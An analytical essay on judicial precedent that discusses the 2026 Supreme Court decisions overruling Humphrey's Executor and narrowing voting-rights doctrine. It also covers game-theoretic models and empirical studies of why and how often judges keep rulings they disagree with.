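An interim order does not overrule a precedent, so in the months between that order and the final decision, Slaughter still had on her side a unanimous Supreme Court ruling about her own agency. She was out of her job all the same. In Wilcox's case, Kagan objected that the majority was using the emergency docket, the Court's channel for urgent requests, "to overrule or revise existing law".

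### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Supreme Court settled the question in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three. Roberts argued for the majority that, under the Constitution's text and early history, the president must be able to dismiss at will anyone who exercises executive power. He thought little remained of *Humphrey's Executor* beyond the remark that an agency with no executive power might be independent. "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it", he wrote, and he found that every stare decisis factor favoured doing so. Justice Sotomayor, joined in dissent by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, responded to him on each factor.

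Roberts had the easier case to make about the quality of the 1935 ruling's reasoning. He thought the Court had attached the prefix "quasi" to plainly executive work, such as investigating and prosecuting companies. In 1952 Justice Robert Jackson had compared that prefix to a bedspread thrown over an unmade bed. Sotomayor replied that "quasi-judicial" was an established legal term by the early nineteenth century, and that James Madison had seen reasons to protect officers whose duties were partly judicial. But she did not claim that the FTC exercises no executive power, and Roberts accused her of keeping the parts of the ruling she liked. She was defending the ruling as *Morrison* had reinterpreted it, and after 38 years that version had a fair claim to be the precedent.

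Roberts and Sotomayor disagreed about whether *Humphrey's Executor* was consistent with the Court's later cases. Roberts wrote that keeping it would require the Court to depart from almost every later case on removal, and that the Court had applied the ruling only once, in 1958. Sotomayor counted *Morrison* as an extension of the ruling and pointed out that the Court had accepted a single layer of protection from removal in 2010. She thought there were few cases because there had been few disputes, since more than a dozen presidents had accepted such agencies and none had vetoed a bill creating one.

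Roberts argued that the rule was unworkable by listing competing views of which agencies it protected, including every agency run by a group, only those balanced between the parties, and those with some executive power but not a lot. Sotomayor answered that Congress had applied the rule for ninety years without difficulty. She wrote that the disagreement among lower courts dated from "the past year or so" and blamed it on the Court's own "emergency-docket abandonment" of the precedent.

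The dates support her only in part. Of the four lower-court opinions that Roberts cited for the competing views, three came before the interim order of May 2025. *Seila Law* is a more likely cause. In that 2020 case, the Court wrote that the exception did not cover agencies with substantial executive power, which gave judges much more reason to ask how much was too much. So the Court probably did cause much of the confusion it cited, but the confusion began well before the emergency orders.

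Sotomayor also thought the new rule would be harder to apply than the old one. The majority left open what happens to Tax Court judges and lower-ranking officials. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's distinct history. She asked how closely another agency's history would have to resemble the Federal Reserve's.

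The remaining consideration was reliance. Within weeks of the 1935 decision, the House of Representatives had amended the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board to write the ruling into it, and Congress went on to create dozens of similar agencies. Roberts did not deny this, but called it "precisely the problem". He argued that an agency shielded from the president tends to become more obedient to Congress, quoting an article Kagan wrote as a professor in 2001. In his view, Congress had therefore relied on the ruling to take power for itself, which was not a legitimate interest. He compared this to adverse possession, the rule by which someone who occupies land for long enough can become its owner, and said that no branch of government can acquire power that way.

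Sotomayor replied that this "gets *stare decisis* backwards". If reliance on a ruling is illegitimate because the ruling was wrong, reliance can never be a reason to keep a wrong ruling, and only wrong rulings need that reason. She seems right. Under Roberts's argument, reliance by Congress would not count in any dispute over the division of power between the branches. The reliance here was also unusually concrete. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, suggested in a separate opinion that Congress might never have given these agencies so much power without the protection. He added that Congress may now need enough votes to override a veto to take the power back, according to the Congressional Research Service.

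### Inconsistency of the Court's own making

Roberts wrote that *Humphrey's Executor* was "far out of step" with later cases, but it was out of step partly because of opinions he had written himself. Kagan had called a similar move in *Janus* bootstrapping. Judges who dislike a precedent can criticise it while declining to extend it, wait for lower courts to disagree about what is left, and then cite the criticism as evidence that the precedent is inconsistent with later cases and the disagreement as evidence that it is unworkable. Each step may be defensible, but the inconsistency and unworkability then mostly reflect the present judges' long-standing dislike of the ruling.

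Some of this evidence is still useful. One way to sort it is to set aside the opinions of the judges who now want to overrule and see how much inconsistency remains. Quite a lot remains for *Humphrey's Executor*. In decisions from 1976, 1983 and 1986, the Court treated three tasks as executive work: suing to enforce a law, making binding rules, and interpreting a statute in order to carry it out. The admission in *Morrison* is even stronger evidence, because it came from justices who were voting to uphold a protection against removal. So the 1935 reasoning had failed by 1988, before Roberts joined the Court. But the outcome still held, and between 1935 and 2010 the Court never struck down a law that limited the president to dismissing an official for cause.

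There are still reasonable arguments for proceeding slowly. Re argues that narrowing a precedent upsets fewer expectations than overruling it and signals that an area of law is in flux, which gives private parties, legislatures and other courts time to respond. Narrowing also lets the Court change its mind, since later judges can widen the ruling again without overruling anything. A contributor to SCOTUSblog adds that when a precedent is unclear, the people affected usually know not to rely on it too heavily.

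On this view Congress had sixteen years' notice, starting in 2010, but the notice was contradictory. In *Seila Law*, in a part of his opinion that Alito and Kavanaugh joined, Roberts suggested that Congress could fix the defect in the consumer finance agency by having several members run it. If Congress had followed this suggestion in 2020, it would have created the kind of agency that all three voted against in 2026. A warning is useful only if the court is frank about what it is doing, and Re himself says that a court that narrows a precedent should admit that its reading may not be the strongest one. He also concedes that repeated narrowing can leave the law full of exceptions, while people wait for the court to weaken it further.

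### *Louisiana v. Callais*

Sometimes an expected overruling never comes. The Voting Rights Act forbids electoral arrangements that leave racial minorities with less opportunity than other voters to elect the candidates they want. Under *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), voters who challenge a district map must show that a minority group is large and compact enough to form a majority in a reasonable district, that its members tend to vote alike, and that the majority votes as a bloc for other candidates. A court then considers all the circumstances. The Court applied this framework against Alabama, 5–4, in *Allen v. Milligan* (2023).

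In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided on 29 April 2026, Alito wrote for six Supreme Court justices that the framework needed only an update. A challenger's sample map may no longer use race as a criterion, and it must meet all the state's legitimate goals, including its political ones. The evidence on voting must control for party. Past discrimination now counts for much less. A state is liable only if the evidence strongly suggests that it intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. Alito justified the update partly by social progress in the South and partly by the close match there between race and party, which gives litigants a reason to present a partisan complaint as a racial one.

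Every justice who decided *Gingles* had left the Court by then, but its membership had not changed since *Allen*. Roberts and Kavanaugh were in the majority both times. Kavanaugh had written in 2023 that all the justices agreed the statute "establishes an effects test, not an intent test", as Fritze recalls. So a court can drop a commitment this way without new judges, although new judges make it more likely.

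Kagan wrote in dissent that the majority had overturned the Court's precedents without good reason. Alito answered, "We have not overruled *Allen*", reasoning that the Court in 2023 had dealt only with Alabama's arguments. By calling the change an update, the majority also avoided the especially high bar for overruling a decision about a statute. That bar had protected the patent ruling in *Kimble*.

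Alito's claim can be tested against Raz's requirement that a narrowed rule still support the original result. The voters who won in 2023 should also win under the new standard. According to the official summary of *Callais*, the Court in *Allen* never considered whether challengers must separate race from politics. The two decisions therefore need not conflict, but it remains unclear whether Alabama's voters could have met the new requirement. When their litigation returned to the Court in *Allen v. Caster*, Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that the *Callais* majority had changed the legal standard for such claims while insisting that *Allen* remained good law.

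## Why judges keep rulings they disagree with

Gibbs and Stephen gave reasons of principle for upholding the Australian Senate law in 1977, though no higher court could have made them uphold it. Some lawyers and economists have looked for an explanation that would apply even to judges who lack such principles and simply want the law to match their own views.

### A truce between two blocs

In a 1982 article defending the US Supreme Court against charges of inconsistency, Frank Easterbrook suggested that a justice may follow his predecessors' rules "so that successors will follow his rules in turn" (quoted in Rasmusen 1994, *Judicial Legitimacy as a Repeated Game*).

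*Social Constraint or Implicit Collusion?* (O'Hara 1993) considers two judges with opposed views who take turns hearing cases. If each ignores the other's rulings, the law changes whenever the other judge sits, and neither gains much from deciding a case her way. O'Hara calls this "nonproductive competition" and argues that both are better off if they tacitly agree to follow each other's precedents. The judges face a prisoner's dilemma, as Cameron, Kornhauser and Parameswaran (2019) point out in *Stare decisis and judicial log-rolls*. Each does better in the current case by deciding it her own way, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both do this. Because they will continue to take turns, each may keep to the agreement for fear that the other will retaliate by ignoring her precedents.

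An invented example shows when that threat is strong enough. Two blocs compete for control of a supreme court, and each dislikes some of the other's rulings. The bloc in control this term can gain g by overruling. If it does, the truce ends, and from then on whichever bloc is in control overrules what it likes. The first bloc then gains g in every later term it controls, which happens with chance p, and loses L in every term the other bloc controls. Keeping the truce is worth zero. The bloc values a gain or loss next term at d times the same amount now, the term after that at d², and so on, where d is a discount factor below one. Added up over all later terms, these weights come to d/(1−d), so the bloc keeps the precedent when:

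g ≤ d/(1−d) × ((1−p)L − pg)

The left side is the gain from overruling now, and the right side is the loss the bloc expects later. If g is 1, L is 2 and d is 0.9, then d/(1−d) is 9.

| Chance of control in each later term | Gain now | Expected later loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 | keep |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.8 | keep |
| 0.7 | 1 | −0.9 (a further gain) | overrule |
| 0.8 | 1 | −3.6 (a further gain) | overrule |

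The bloc switches to overruling at p = 17/27, or about 0.63. The other bloc faces the same calculation with its own chance of control, so the truce lasts only while p stays between about 0.37 and 0.63. Greater patience widens this range only slightly. Even a bloc that barely discounts the future will overrule once its chance of control passes two-thirds, because it then expects to gain more than it loses in an average term without precedent. The truce also requires L to be larger than g. If a bloc gains as much from overturning the other side's rulings as it loses when its own are overturned, then at even odds it expects no net loss if the truce collapses.

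The formula assumes that a weighted coin toss decides control each term, which poorly describes the US Supreme Court, where justices serve for life and the bloc in control this year will probably be in control next year. Suppose instead that a bloc is certain to control the court for this term and the next three, and that a fair coin decides every term after that. The bloc gains about 3.44 from overruling over the first four terms and has an expected loss of about 3.28 afterwards, so it overrules. If it were certain of only three terms in all, the gain would be about 2.71 and the expected loss about 3.65, so it would keep the precedent. Slow turnover can therefore break the truce even when neither bloc has a long-run advantage.

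One judge's departure had just shifted the balance of the court in 1977, so Gibbs and Stephen had little reason to expect lasting control. Their votes are roughly what the truce explanation predicts. It also predicts that a majority with two votes to spare, and likely to last for years, will overrule more freely.

### Judges who will never meet

Two blocs can retaliate against each other because both outlast their members. A single judge cannot repay a dead predecessor or be punished by one. Rasmusen's model deals with this by making each judge depend on her successors. He adapted it from an economic model in which young people support the old because they expect the next generation to do the same for them.

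In Rasmusen's model, each judge decides one new question and a number of old ones, each settled by a different predecessor. Following a predecessor's ruling lowers her payoff by x. Each later judge who follows her own ruling raises it by y, discounted at a rate r for every step into the future. In his example, there are twenty old rulings, x is 100, y is 200 and r is 5%. Judges do best if each follows the fourteen most recent rulings. Following a fifteenth would lower a judge's payoff by 100 now, while the extra future follower would add only about 96 after discounting. But every judge would still be better off under a norm of following all twenty than with no precedent at all, so self-interested judges could sustain that norm too.

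Judges could also end up following no precedent at all. A judge who expects her successors to ignore her rulings gains nothing by following earlier ones, so she doesn't, and if every judge expects this, they are all correct. Whether precedent holds therefore depends largely on what judges expect to happen to someone who breaks it. If later judges would obey her rulings regardless, she loses nothing by breaking precedent. If only her immediate successor is supposed to punish her, by ignoring every precedent, she has no reason to believe he will, because he would do better to forgive her and protect his own rulings.

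In Rasmusen's model, two kinds of punishment can keep judges following precedent. Under the first, a single violation ends the practice for good. Under the second, later judges ignore only the violator's rulings, and they treat anyone who follows those rulings as a violator too. Rasmusen prefers the second, because under the first one confused judge would eventually end the practice for everyone. He also finds that judges can sustain a laxer norm that lets each of them break one precedent without penalty. This norm seems closest to how real supreme courts behave, since they occasionally overrule a precedent and still follow others.

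A lax norm works only if judges agree on how many violations to tolerate. Rasmusen admits that they would struggle to coordinate on a limit of, say, seven each. Hoyer (2026) describes US Supreme Court justices' views of stare decisis as idiosyncratic, and their five opinions in *Ramos* support that description. If judges disagree about whether a departure from precedent is an overdue correction or a violation, they can't be sure which departures will bring punishment.

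The model also suggests a reason for the rule that dicta do not bind. If they did, Rasmusen writes, a judge could use a six-hundred-page bankruptcy opinion to settle the law on abortion, copyright and criminal evidence. Her successors would then have little new law left to make, and so little reason to follow earlier rulings.

Rasmusen's model has no blocs, but he does consider judges who follow precedent whatever anyone else does. They can make other judges less likely to follow precedent, because they don't punish violators. With his numbers and a norm of following fourteen rulings, a self-interested judge stops complying once more than about 29% of later judges would follow her rulings regardless. Successors who agree with her would have the same effect. A judge who expects her allies to run the court for decades therefore has little reason to respect old rulings, because her own are safe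 anyway.

Cameron and colleagues object that Rasmusen's result depends on a kind of vanity, because his judge must value having others follow her ruling more than she dislikes following theirs. If she cares only about how cases come out, she gives the two equal weight. Then, if judges discount the future at all, the only stable outcome is that they all disregard precedent.

### Trading small losses for large ones

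Cameron and colleagues show that judges can gain from precedent even if they care only about outcomes. Put in terms of driving speeds, their example has two judges who decide whether a driver was going fast enough to owe damages. The strict judge draws the line at 60 miles per hour and the lenient judge at 80, so they disagree only about drivers in between. The crucial assumption is that a judge minds a decision she thinks is wrong more when the case lies further from her own line. The strict judge's loss is 5 when a driver who did 65 gets off and 15 when a driver who did 75 does. The lenient judge's loss is 15 when the first driver has to pay and 5 when the second does.

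Suppose half the disputed cases involve drivers who did 65, the other half involve drivers who did 75, and each judge hears half of each group. If each judge applies her own line, she dislikes all of the other's decisions, and her average loss over all the cases is 5. If both use a line at 70, the strict judge dislikes every decision at 65 and the lenient judge every decision at 75. Each still dislikes half of all the decisions, but her loss from each of those is only 5, so her average loss falls to 2.5. Sharing a line would not reduce their losses if judges minded all wrong decisions equally.

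This gives a reason for L to exceed g. A judge who abandons the line at 70 gains an average of 2.5 in the cases she hears and loses an average of 7.5 in those the other judge hears.

Cameron and colleagues predict that when one bloc gains strength, it will become less willing to compromise and the weaker bloc more willing, so the compromise moves toward the stronger bloc's view. If disputed speeds are spread evenly and the strict bloc hears half the cases, both blocs gain from any line between about 66 and 74, but if it hears 90% of them, both gain only from a line between about 61 and 66. The practice of following precedent can survive this shift even though a ruling that set the line at 70 cannot. A court in this position might keep its old precedents in name while rewriting them, as critics accused Roberts of doing in *June Medical*.

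Their model also assumes that the deciding judge is drawn separately for each case, which fits a court that sits in panels. They think something similar may happen on the US Supreme Court but concede that their conclusions do not carry over directly. A bloc certain to control the court for many years would face the same temptation as in the truce, whatever the line.

Cameron and colleagues also find that judges who are too impatient to accept a single line may still agree on the extreme cases and leave the middle to whoever is sitting. They think American law on police searches fits this pattern. Judges broadly agree about warrantless intrusions into a home and about drugs in plain view in a car, but decisions about many of the cases in between seem chaotic. Precedent is also easier to sustain, they find, when judges disagree about a larger share of cases, because both sides would then lose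 more if it broke down. On this account, a deeply divided court can keep its precedents as long as neither side feels secure.

All of this assumes that cases can be ordered along a line, as driving speeds can. *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World* (Callander and Clark 2017) does not assume that judges can easily order the facts of cases. Abortion and voting rights have no obvious scale like miles per hour, and a judge who thinks *Roe* was egregiously wrong may see no worthwhile compromise.

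### Saving effort

Benjamin Cardozo, who sat on New York's highest court and later on the US Supreme Court, gave a more mundane reason in *The Nature of the Judicial Process* (1921). He warned that judges could hardly bear the workload if litigants could reopen every past decision in every case.

Baker and Mezzetti (2012), in *A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence*, model a court that does not know what the best rule is. In each case it can investigate, which takes effort, or follow a similar precedent and risk a mistake. Their 2010 working paper gives the example of a court that has held a landowner liable to preschool children who were hurt while trespassing in his sand pit. If a six-year-old is hurt next, the court can safely apply the old ruling. If the next case involves drunken teenagers, it may need to investigate again. Nobody in this model punishes a judge for departing from precedent,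 and she follows it less in areas where mistakes do more harm. Some bad rulings last forever because finding out that they are bad would take more effort than it is worth.

The judges in Baker and Mezzetti's model all want the same thing, so there are no rival blocs, and lasting control of the court would change little. A secure majority would still be short of time, so it would probably leave most old rulings alone and work on the few it cared about, which are also the ones people outside the court notice.

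Saving effort is a good explanation of why judges follow rulings they have never examined, but it does not fit Gibbs and Stephen well. They had already worked out their own view of the Senate law and could have followed it in 1977 with no extra effort.

*Why Stare Decisis?* (Anderlini, Felli and Riboni, 2011) starts from another feature of courts, that they rule after people have made most of their economic decisions. A judge may then be tempted to be lenient with the party in front of her, even though people who expect leniency will behave worse in future. Precedent makes her weigh that effect, because her ruling will govern later cases. This explains why a court would benefit from following precedent, but it doesn't give a judge who wants to depart from precedent today a reason to follow it.

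### Fear of losing obedience

A court has no police force or budget to enforce its rulings, so it depends on other people to obey them. Gentithes thinks a high court needs stare decisis to earn citizens' respect. If he is right, a judge who keeps a ruling she dislikes is helping to ensure that people obey the rulings she writes later.

Rasmusen doubted that the public cares, because he thought Americans judged courts by results. He pointed out that the debates over *Roe* and Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court were about policy, with little attention to legal craft. He added that people need some expertise to notice when a judge has ignored the law without admitting it. *Courts, Cooperation, and Legitimacy* distinguishes between two audiences. For people who know little about the courts, symbols, rituals and lessons about judges being above politics matter most, while educated observers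 also look for self-restraint and good opinions. If that is right, a court that breaks precedent loses respect mainly among lawyers and others who follow the court closely.

A bloc that expects to run the court for twenty years has the most to lose if people stop obeying it, so lasting control should strengthen this fear, whereas it should weaken the truce. But the fear protects popular rulings much better than unpopular ones. It also gives a secure majority a reason to narrow a ruling quietly instead of overruling it, the practice Friedman complained about. And the fear weakens when the majority's political allies hold the presidency and Congress, because the officials most able to defy the court then have little desire to.

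### Duty or strategy

Many judges would say these theories miss the obvious explanation, which is that they follow precedent because they think it is their duty. Gibbs may have meant it when he wrote in *Knight v Knight* that he was bound. *Supreme Court Norms of Impersonality*, a review of a book by the law professor Randy Kozel, takes this side. Kozel bases precedent on the principle that all officials, including judges, "are bound by rules", and the reviewer agrees that more is at stake than the Court's approval rating. Judges' belief that they have this duty is enough to explain their behaviour, and whether they really have it is a separate, moral question.

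Rasmusen thinks that many judges, perhaps most, have modest aims and weak views about policy, and that years on a lower court have usually accustomed them to obeying precedent. But he is wary of relying on judges' character and habits, because able lawyers with a strong sense of duty are scarce, and many of the others become judges partly to leave a mark on the law.

Duty and strategy can also work together. Judges might learn to follow precedent as a duty, without weighing their own interests, while the practice survives because it happens to suit them all. This arrangement is fragile, though, if Rasmusen is right that dutiful judges make it safer for others to ignore precedent.

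Judges' opinions are weak evidence of their motives, since a strategic judge would also write that she was bound by precedent. Votes in a judge's last term may be weak evidence too, because a strategic judge might still follow precedent as faithfully as a dutiful one. She will not be there to benefit from other judges' cooperation, but her bloc will, and in Rasmusen's model she cares about what happens to her rulings after she leaves.

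Retaliation would be stronger evidence for Rasmusen's version of the theory. Under the norm he prefers, judges should give less weight to rulings by colleagues who have broken precedent, and a judge who acts from duty has no reason to do this. Judges hardly ever say they do it, which counts somewhat against his version, but a retaliating judge would have good reason to call the old ruling badly reasoned instead.

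Benjamin and Vanberg (2016), in *Judicial Retirements and the Staying Power of U.S. Supreme Court Decisions*, argue that lower-court judges use the retirement of justices as a rough guide to how much deference a Supreme Court ruling deserves. A ruling is no less binding after the justices who wrote it retire, so a judge moved only by duty should ignore retirements, while one who is guessing what the present justices would do should take them into account. The justices themselves have no higher court to worry about, so their reasons for keeping a ruling may differ.

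The best way to tell whether judges act from duty or are observing a truce is probably to see what they do when control of the court changes. A judge who acts from duty would go on keeping rulings she dislikes after her bloc wins a secure majority, while one who was observing a truce would stop. Deciding votes, like Gibbs's and Stephen's, are the strongest evidence, because a judge gives up nothing by deferring when her vote makes no difference.

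Roberts has lived through such a change. Republican presidents had appointed five of the nine justices when the Court decided *June Medical*, and six after Barrett joined. In *Dobbs* he still declined to overrule *Roe* outright, which is consistent with duty, but the other five Republican appointees did not need his vote, and he was ready to discard the viability line. In 2026 he wrote the opinion that overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which fits the truce explanation. But he had already called that decision's reasoning outdated in *Seila Law*, before the sixth appointment, so he may have thought from the start that *Humphrey's Executor* was bad enough to overrule and the 2016 abortion ruling was not.

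## How well precedent survives a change of judges

A few votes by one chief justice cannot show how often judges keep old rulings, or whether they do so out of duty or convenience. Political scientists have looked for better evidence in counts of overruled decisions and in the votes of many judges over many years.

### Counting overrulings

The US Supreme Court overruled an earlier decision in 21 of the 1,471 cases it decided in its 2005 to 2024 terms, according to Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* (April 2026). Over its whole history, it has done so in 236 of 29,202 cases, or less than 1%.

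| Terms | Cases decided | Cases that overruled | Share of cases | Average per term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1964 | 2,531 | 30 | 1.2% | 1.5 |
| 1965–1984 | 3,269 | 69 | 2.1% | 3.5 |
| 1985–2004 | 2,209 | 44 | 2.0% | 2.2 |
| 2005–2024 | 1,471 | 21 | 1.4% | 1.1 |

The recent fall in overrulings looks much steeper per term than per case, because the Court now hears far fewer cases. Justice Barrett told the *New York Times* that the Roberts Court had overruled precedent about once a year, compared with two and a half or three times a year under Chief Justices Rehnquist and Warren Burger. Howe, in *Overturning precedent on the Roberts court* (2025), compares these rates with the Court's caseload, which averaged 131.5 majority opinions a term under Burger and 65.6 under Roberts. A court that decides half as many cases will overrule precedent less often each year, even if it is just as willing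 to do so in any given case.

Adler's *Still the Stare Decisis Court (At Least For Now)* (2025) compared the rate at which the Roberts Court overruled precedent before and after Barrett joined in October 2020. The rate was lower afterwards on all three of its measures, though the difference was minimal on one. Adler suspects that the justices find it easiest to agree on overruling decisions that conservative lawyers have attacked for years, and that there may be fewer of these than people think.

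Comparisons of overruling rates depend on where a study divides the periods. A 2024 study summarised in Wake Up To Politics' *How Often Does the Supreme Court Overturn Precedent?* (2026) counted 2.2 overruled precedents a term between 2017 and 2024, compared with 1.6 for Roberts's whole tenure. The Court decided *Janus* and *Ramos* after 2017 but before Barrett arrived, so they raise the rate for the later period in that study and for the earlier period in Adler's.

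Adler found a clearer change in the direction of the overrulings. While Anthony Kennedy often held the deciding vote, the Court's overrulings moved the law both left and right. Since Barrett joined, every overruling that Adler could classify has moved it to the right. The new appointments seem to have had more effect on which precedents the Court overruled than on how many.

Morrison (2026), in *John Roberts*, thinks the overrulings stand out for their breadth and importance. He lists at least ten major areas in which the Court has overturned the law since 2005. *Slaughter* counts as one overruling, just as a ruling on a minor point of evidence would, but it probably ends protection from dismissal at dozens of agencies. But some of his examples are not overrulings. He concedes that the Court had no earlier decision to overrule when it gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution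 in 2024.

Adler argued in an earlier post, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Notes on "The Restrained Roberts Court"*, that no neutral measure of a precedent's importance exists. The 2024 study used a rough one, whether the overruling made the front page of the *New York Times*. Under Earl Warren 61% of overrulings did, compared with 28% under Burger, 42% under Rehnquist and about 41% under Roberts. Multiplying these shares by the number of overrulings per term gives nearly two front-page overrulings a term under Warren, about one under Burger and Rehnquist, and two-thirds of one under Roberts. On this evidence, Morrison is right that the Roberts Court has overruled important precedents, but earlier courts did so more often.

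Pew's and Adler's counts both end before late June 2026, when the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* and *Colorado II* on consecutive days. Two in a term is about double the recent average, but the Court also overruled precedents in two cases in June 2018. These counts leave out precedents the Court narrowed or "updated" without overruling.

### Why a low rate proves little

Suppose a court has made a thousand rulings and its new judges disagree with twenty of them. Over ten years they decide seven hundred cases and overrule all twenty, each in a separate case. Their overruling rate is below 3%, yet they have never followed a ruling they thought wrong. The other 680 cases did not test precedent, because the judges agreed with the old law or nobody had asked them to change it.

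Cases that would test precedent are hard to find because they often never reach the court. When lawyers say the law is well established, their clients tend to comply or settle. The Supreme Court takes fewer than a hundred of the thousands of petitions it receives each term. Four justices must vote to take a case, so, as Adler points out, the three liberal justices cannot make the Court reconsider a precedent they dislike. Counting the precedents a court has left alone doesn't show whether its judges respected them, were indifferent to them or feared losing.

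The Court's control over its docket can also raise the rate of overruling. If four justices take a case because they hope to overrule a precedent, overrulings will be more common among decided cases than among all the questions that precedents govern. Epstein's figure of 4% for explicit overrulings avoids part of this problem, because she counted only cases in which an advocate had attacked a precedent.

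The ages of overruled decisions are a little more informative. Of the 292 in Pew's data, 57% had stood for less than 25 years and 24% for a decade or less. Justices serve for about twenty years on average, so the Court overruled many of these decisions while some of the justices who made them were still serving. But these figures leave out the thousands of decisions that survived, so to learn whether precedent restrains judges, researchers have to follow individual judges or track every ruling from the day the Court made it.

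### What dissenters do the next time

Segal and Spaeth (1996), in *The influence of stare decisis*, identified justices who had dissented from landmark Supreme Court rulings and examined how they voted when later cases raised the same issue. They counted dissenters who switched to the ruling's position as following precedent, and those who voted against it again as following their own preferences.

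Justice Potter Stewart dissented in 1965 from *Griswold v. Connecticut*, which protected married couples' use of contraceptives. When the Court relied on the same reasoning in *Roe v. Wade* eight years later, he voted with the majority and wrote that he now accepted *Griswold*.

Switches like this were rare. Of the 346 votes that Segal and Spaeth examined, 90.8% matched the justice's earlier view, and the other 9.2%, about 32 votes, followed the precedent instead. Only Stewart and Powell, who both sat near the middle of the Court, followed their own views less than 80% of the time. Their lower rates depended heavily on a few disputes, since one ruling accounted for all five of Powell's switches and one for three of Stewart's six.

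If these figures are typical, Gibbs and Stephen were highly unusual. *Majority Rule or Minority Will*, a 1999 book by the same two authors, Spaeth and Segal, similarly concluded that justices are "hardly ever influenced by precedent", apart from a slight effect in the least salient cases. That exception fits the idea that judges follow precedent to save effort, since they would do so first in cases they care little about.

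Other political scientists replied in the same journal in 1996. Brenner and Stier, in "Retesting Segal and Spaeth's Stare Decisis Model", reported more deference to precedent in their own sample, and Donald Songer and Stefanie Lindquist called their reply "Not the Whole Story". The design has several weaknesses. Dissenters feel most strongly about landmark rulings, so we should expect them to defer least in those cases. A justice who votes against extending a ruling may honestly believe it doesn't apply to the new case. And if a former dissenter accepts a ruling completely, lawyers may stop bringing the cases in which he could show it.

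There is also a bias in the other direction, because a justice who switches may have come to agree with the ruling rather than deferred to precedent. Correcting for these problems could therefore raise or lower the 9.2%, but the correction would have to be very large to make deference the normal response of a justice who lost a landmark case.

The test also leaves out justices who arrived after the ruling, because they never had a chance to dissent. Occasionally one of them says how he would have voted. *Collegial Influence and Judicial Voting Change*, a study of how new colleagues affect the votes of justices who stay, discusses Tom Clark. He joined the Supreme Court in 1949, just after it held in *Wolf v. Colorado* that state courts could go on using evidence the police had obtained illegally.

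In 1954 the Court heard the appeal of Patrick Irvine, a California bookmaker. Police had entered his house without a warrant and hidden a microphone in his bedroom. Clark wrote that he would have voted the other way in *Wolf* if he had been on the Court then, but that *Wolf* was the law and deserved the justices' respect. The Court upheld Irvine's conviction five to four, so Clark's deference to *Wolf* decided the case.

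Clark's vote in Irvine's case in 1954 provides evidence that *June Medical* and the Australian Senate case could not, because he was a newcomer keeping a ruling he would have opposed. There was no majority for overruling *Wolf* then, even with his vote, so he gave up the result he wanted in Irvine's case but not a chance to change the law. By 1961 four colleagues were ready to join him, and he wrote the opinion in *Mapp v. Ohio* that overruled *Wolf*.

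In their 2008 article "Does Legal Doctrine Matter?", Michael Bailey and Forrest Maltzman tried to measure the effect of precedent without relying on justices to explain their votes frankly. They compared justices with presidents and members of Congress who had taken public positions on the same Supreme Court cases. Politicians have no duty to follow precedent, so if a justice votes to keep a precedent that politicians with similar views want overturned, the difference may be due to the law.

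Bailey and Maltzman found that precedent influenced justices, though how much varied considerably from one justice to another. This suggests a stronger role for precedent than Segal and Spaeth's result does, and the method has the advantage of covering newcomers as well as dissenters. But it assumes that politicians' public positions are their real preferences. A senator who wants to please voters may attack a ruling more fiercely than she would if she had to decide the case.

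### Following the rulings instead

In *Explaining the Overruling of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent*, Spriggs and Hansford (2002) checked whether the Supreme Court had overruled any of 5,971 cases from its 1946 to 1995 terms in each year after they were decided. The Court had overruled 97 of them, or 1.6%. Because the study included cases that were not overruled, Spriggs and Hansford could examine what made a ruling more or less likely to be overruled in a given year.

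They measured change in the bench by ideological distance. They scored each justice by the percentage of his or her career votes in a subject area, such as civil rights, that were liberal. The distance was the gap between the score of the middle justice in the majority that made a ruling and the score of the middle justice on the Court in each later year. Scores of 70 and 40, for example, gave a distance of 30.

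Each extra point of distance raised the yearly risk of overruling by 4.4%. The effect compounds, so a gap of ten points raises the risk by about 54%. The other main results were:

| Feature of the ruling | Change in yearly risk of overruling |
|---|---|
| It interprets a statute, not the Constitution | 48.2% lower |
| It had a one-vote majority | 53.6% higher |
| It was unanimous | 46.9% lower |
| Each separate concurring opinion | 22.4% higher |
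| Each time the Court later distinguished, limited, questioned or criticised it | 57.4% higher |

These percentages apply to a very small starting risk. An average case had about a 0.04% chance of being overruled in its twenty-fifth year and a 97.1% chance of surviving for fifty years. Spriggs and Hansford also imagined a constitutional ruling decided by one vote. If the Court moved over fifty years from complete agreement with the ruling to the greatest ideological distance in their data, the ruling still had a 77.9% chance of surviving. If the Court stayed ideologically close but treated the ruling negatively once every five years, the ruling's chance of surviving fell to 19.6%.

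Spriggs and Hansford concluded that legal norms affect overruling more than the justices' policy preferences do. The lower risk of overruling for statutory rulings supports this conclusion, since justices have policy views about statutes too. The effect of negative treatment is more doubtful evidence, because a new majority that dislikes a ruling may first distinguish it and later overrule it, as the Court did with *Abood*. The change of judges would then explain both steps.

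They replied to this objection that if the Court criticised rulings merely to prepare for overruling them, the criticism should cluster near the end. On average, it came 61.5% of the way through an overruled decision's life, and some overruled decisions had received no negative treatment at all. If negative treatment was mostly a by-product of ideological change, leaving past treatment out of the calculation should also have changed the effect of ideological distance, but it barely did. This last point is the most persuasive. The timing is less convincing, because judges can weaken a ruling over decades, as they did with *Humphrey's Executor*.

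*The U.S. Supreme Court's Incorporation and Interpretation of Precedent* supports the claim that past treatment matters. In its analysis of strongly negative treatment alone, a ruling's earlier negative treatment and its legal relevance both made a difference.

Benjamin and Desmarais found in *Standing the Test of Time* that, among rulings with majorities of the same size, later courts are more likely to treat a ruling negatively if the justices behind it were ideologically close. When control of the court changes, a majority with more varied views is more likely to have included someone whose views resemble those of the new justices.

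### The same question before different judges

Sometimes a close decision comes back to a court within a few years, when little has changed except the judges. Such cases are uncommon, and statistics on thousands of rulings cannot show what happens in them. Powe, in *Intragenerational constitutional overruling*, counted about three dozen significant constitutional rulings since 1937 that the Supreme Court overruled within a single judicial generation. He quotes Justice Scalia's remark that overrulings "rarely occur without changes in the Court's personnel". Four pairs of cases, three of them from other courts, fit Scalia's description closely.

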